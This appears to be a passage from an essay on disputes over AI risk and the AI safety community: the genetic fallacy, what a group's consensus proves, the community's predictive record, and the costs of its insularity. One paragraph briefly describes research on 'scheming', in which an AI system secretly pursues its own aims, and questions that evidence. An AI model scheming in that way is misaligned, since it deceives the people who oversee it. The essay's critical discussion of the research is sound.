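The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to superintelligence. In his view, any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. Scott Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He also accuses Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denies. Pinker replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from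 AI doom. Readers can assess their arguments about intelligence without knowing anything about either man's character or friends.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of how people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was a poor reason to believe this, but later experiments showed that the molecule is a ring. Similarly, where Coxon lived in his twenties has no bearing on whether larger models will be safe. A student might begin to fear AI because of a Harry Potter story, and go on fearing it because all her friends do, and AI might still be dangerous.

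The same rule applies to people who reject warnings about AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. His company sells the chips that AI runs on, which is a reason to check what he says but doesn't make him wrong.

People who can follow an argument should judge it on its merits, but most people can't follow the technical arguments about AI and have to rely on what informed people believe. Coxon's post itself reported what his colleagues believed. When people rely on a group's beliefs, the origins of those beliefs do count as evidence, because they affect how much anyone can learn from the group's agreement.

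Suppose a careful reader accepts a certain argument 60% of the time if its conclusion is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A newcomer asks a room of 20 people what they think.

| What the newcomer finds | How many times likelier this is if the conclusion is true |
|---|---|
| All 20 accept it, and each judged it alone | About 1,000,000 |
| 12 of 20 readers picked at random accept it | 47 |
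| All 20 accept it, but 18 copied two who judged it alone | 4 |
| All 20 accept it, because everyone who disagreed has left | 1 |

In the last case the agreement is not evidence for the conclusion, since the newcomer would have found it whether the conclusion was true or false. A room in which eight people disagree is much better evidence, provided nobody chose who would be in it. To learn anything from the unanimous room, the newcomer would have to know how many people had left, and nobody has counted the readers who rejected the argument about AI. The figure of a million is also unrealistic, because people who have read the same books tend to make the same mistakes.

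The AI safety community probably lies somewhere between these cases. Student groups seem to have kept eager members while losing some critical ones, and Brennan reports that many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones. Both tendencies make agreement among members less informative. This matters for Coxon's warning because AI companies hired many of their safety staff from the community. But the community clearly does not filter out all disagreement. Olvera's unworried colleagues have stayed, and members' estimates of the risk range from a few per cent to near certainty.

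Outsiders can also check a group's record, which depends less on who its members listened to. The Economist leader in Hindustan Times credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would advance, and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their blogs of years ago. Alexander claims that Pinker, by contrast, has doubted further progress at each stage since about 2019. Brennan adds that rationalists were right early about Covid-19, and that their clearest successes have concerned events in the world rather than human nature. Nobody in this dispute has published a full list of what the community got wrong to compare with what it got right. A group that was right about the speed of AI progress when most experts were wrong deserves a hearing on whether AI will kill people, though even a perfect record on speed would not settle that question.

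### What insularity cost, and who was to blame

Insularity can do damage even when the central belief is true. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers were sincere but read too much into what the animals did. Because the paper takes scheming seriously, it raises the concern that much of the evidence comes from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI.

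Critics have made similar complaints about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's inner parts to work out how it computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. University researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers ignore their conferences and then reinvent their methods. A field with more funders and more outside readers would have found such problems sooner, though these complaints don't prove that the research is bad.

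The community's insularity hurt it politically, as became obvious in the autumn of 2026. Because so many of the people, organisations and donors were connected, opponents could talk about the network instead of AI. Warnings from scientists with no such connections would have been harder to dismiss. But Coxon was still heard. Within days, according to the profile in Hindustan Times, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that it was time to slow down.

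Members of the community reply that they would have welcomed others working on the subject. Most academics dismissed it for years, and government funders offered little. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he had found the movement's turn towards AI "a little bit off-putting" but had been "totally wrong", and that without the pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Members also had practical reasons to avoid academic journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is like three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

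David Krueger, a Montreal professor, wrote that some claims on LessWrong convinced established researchers that its members were very confident and knew very little. Those researchers then stayed away, and the members had fewer people to correct them. This is a good explanation of how the field became insular, and the two sides probably made each other worse.

The community has less excuse for being insular now that universities have plenty of students who want to work on AI safety. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish first, still admits new members only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough.
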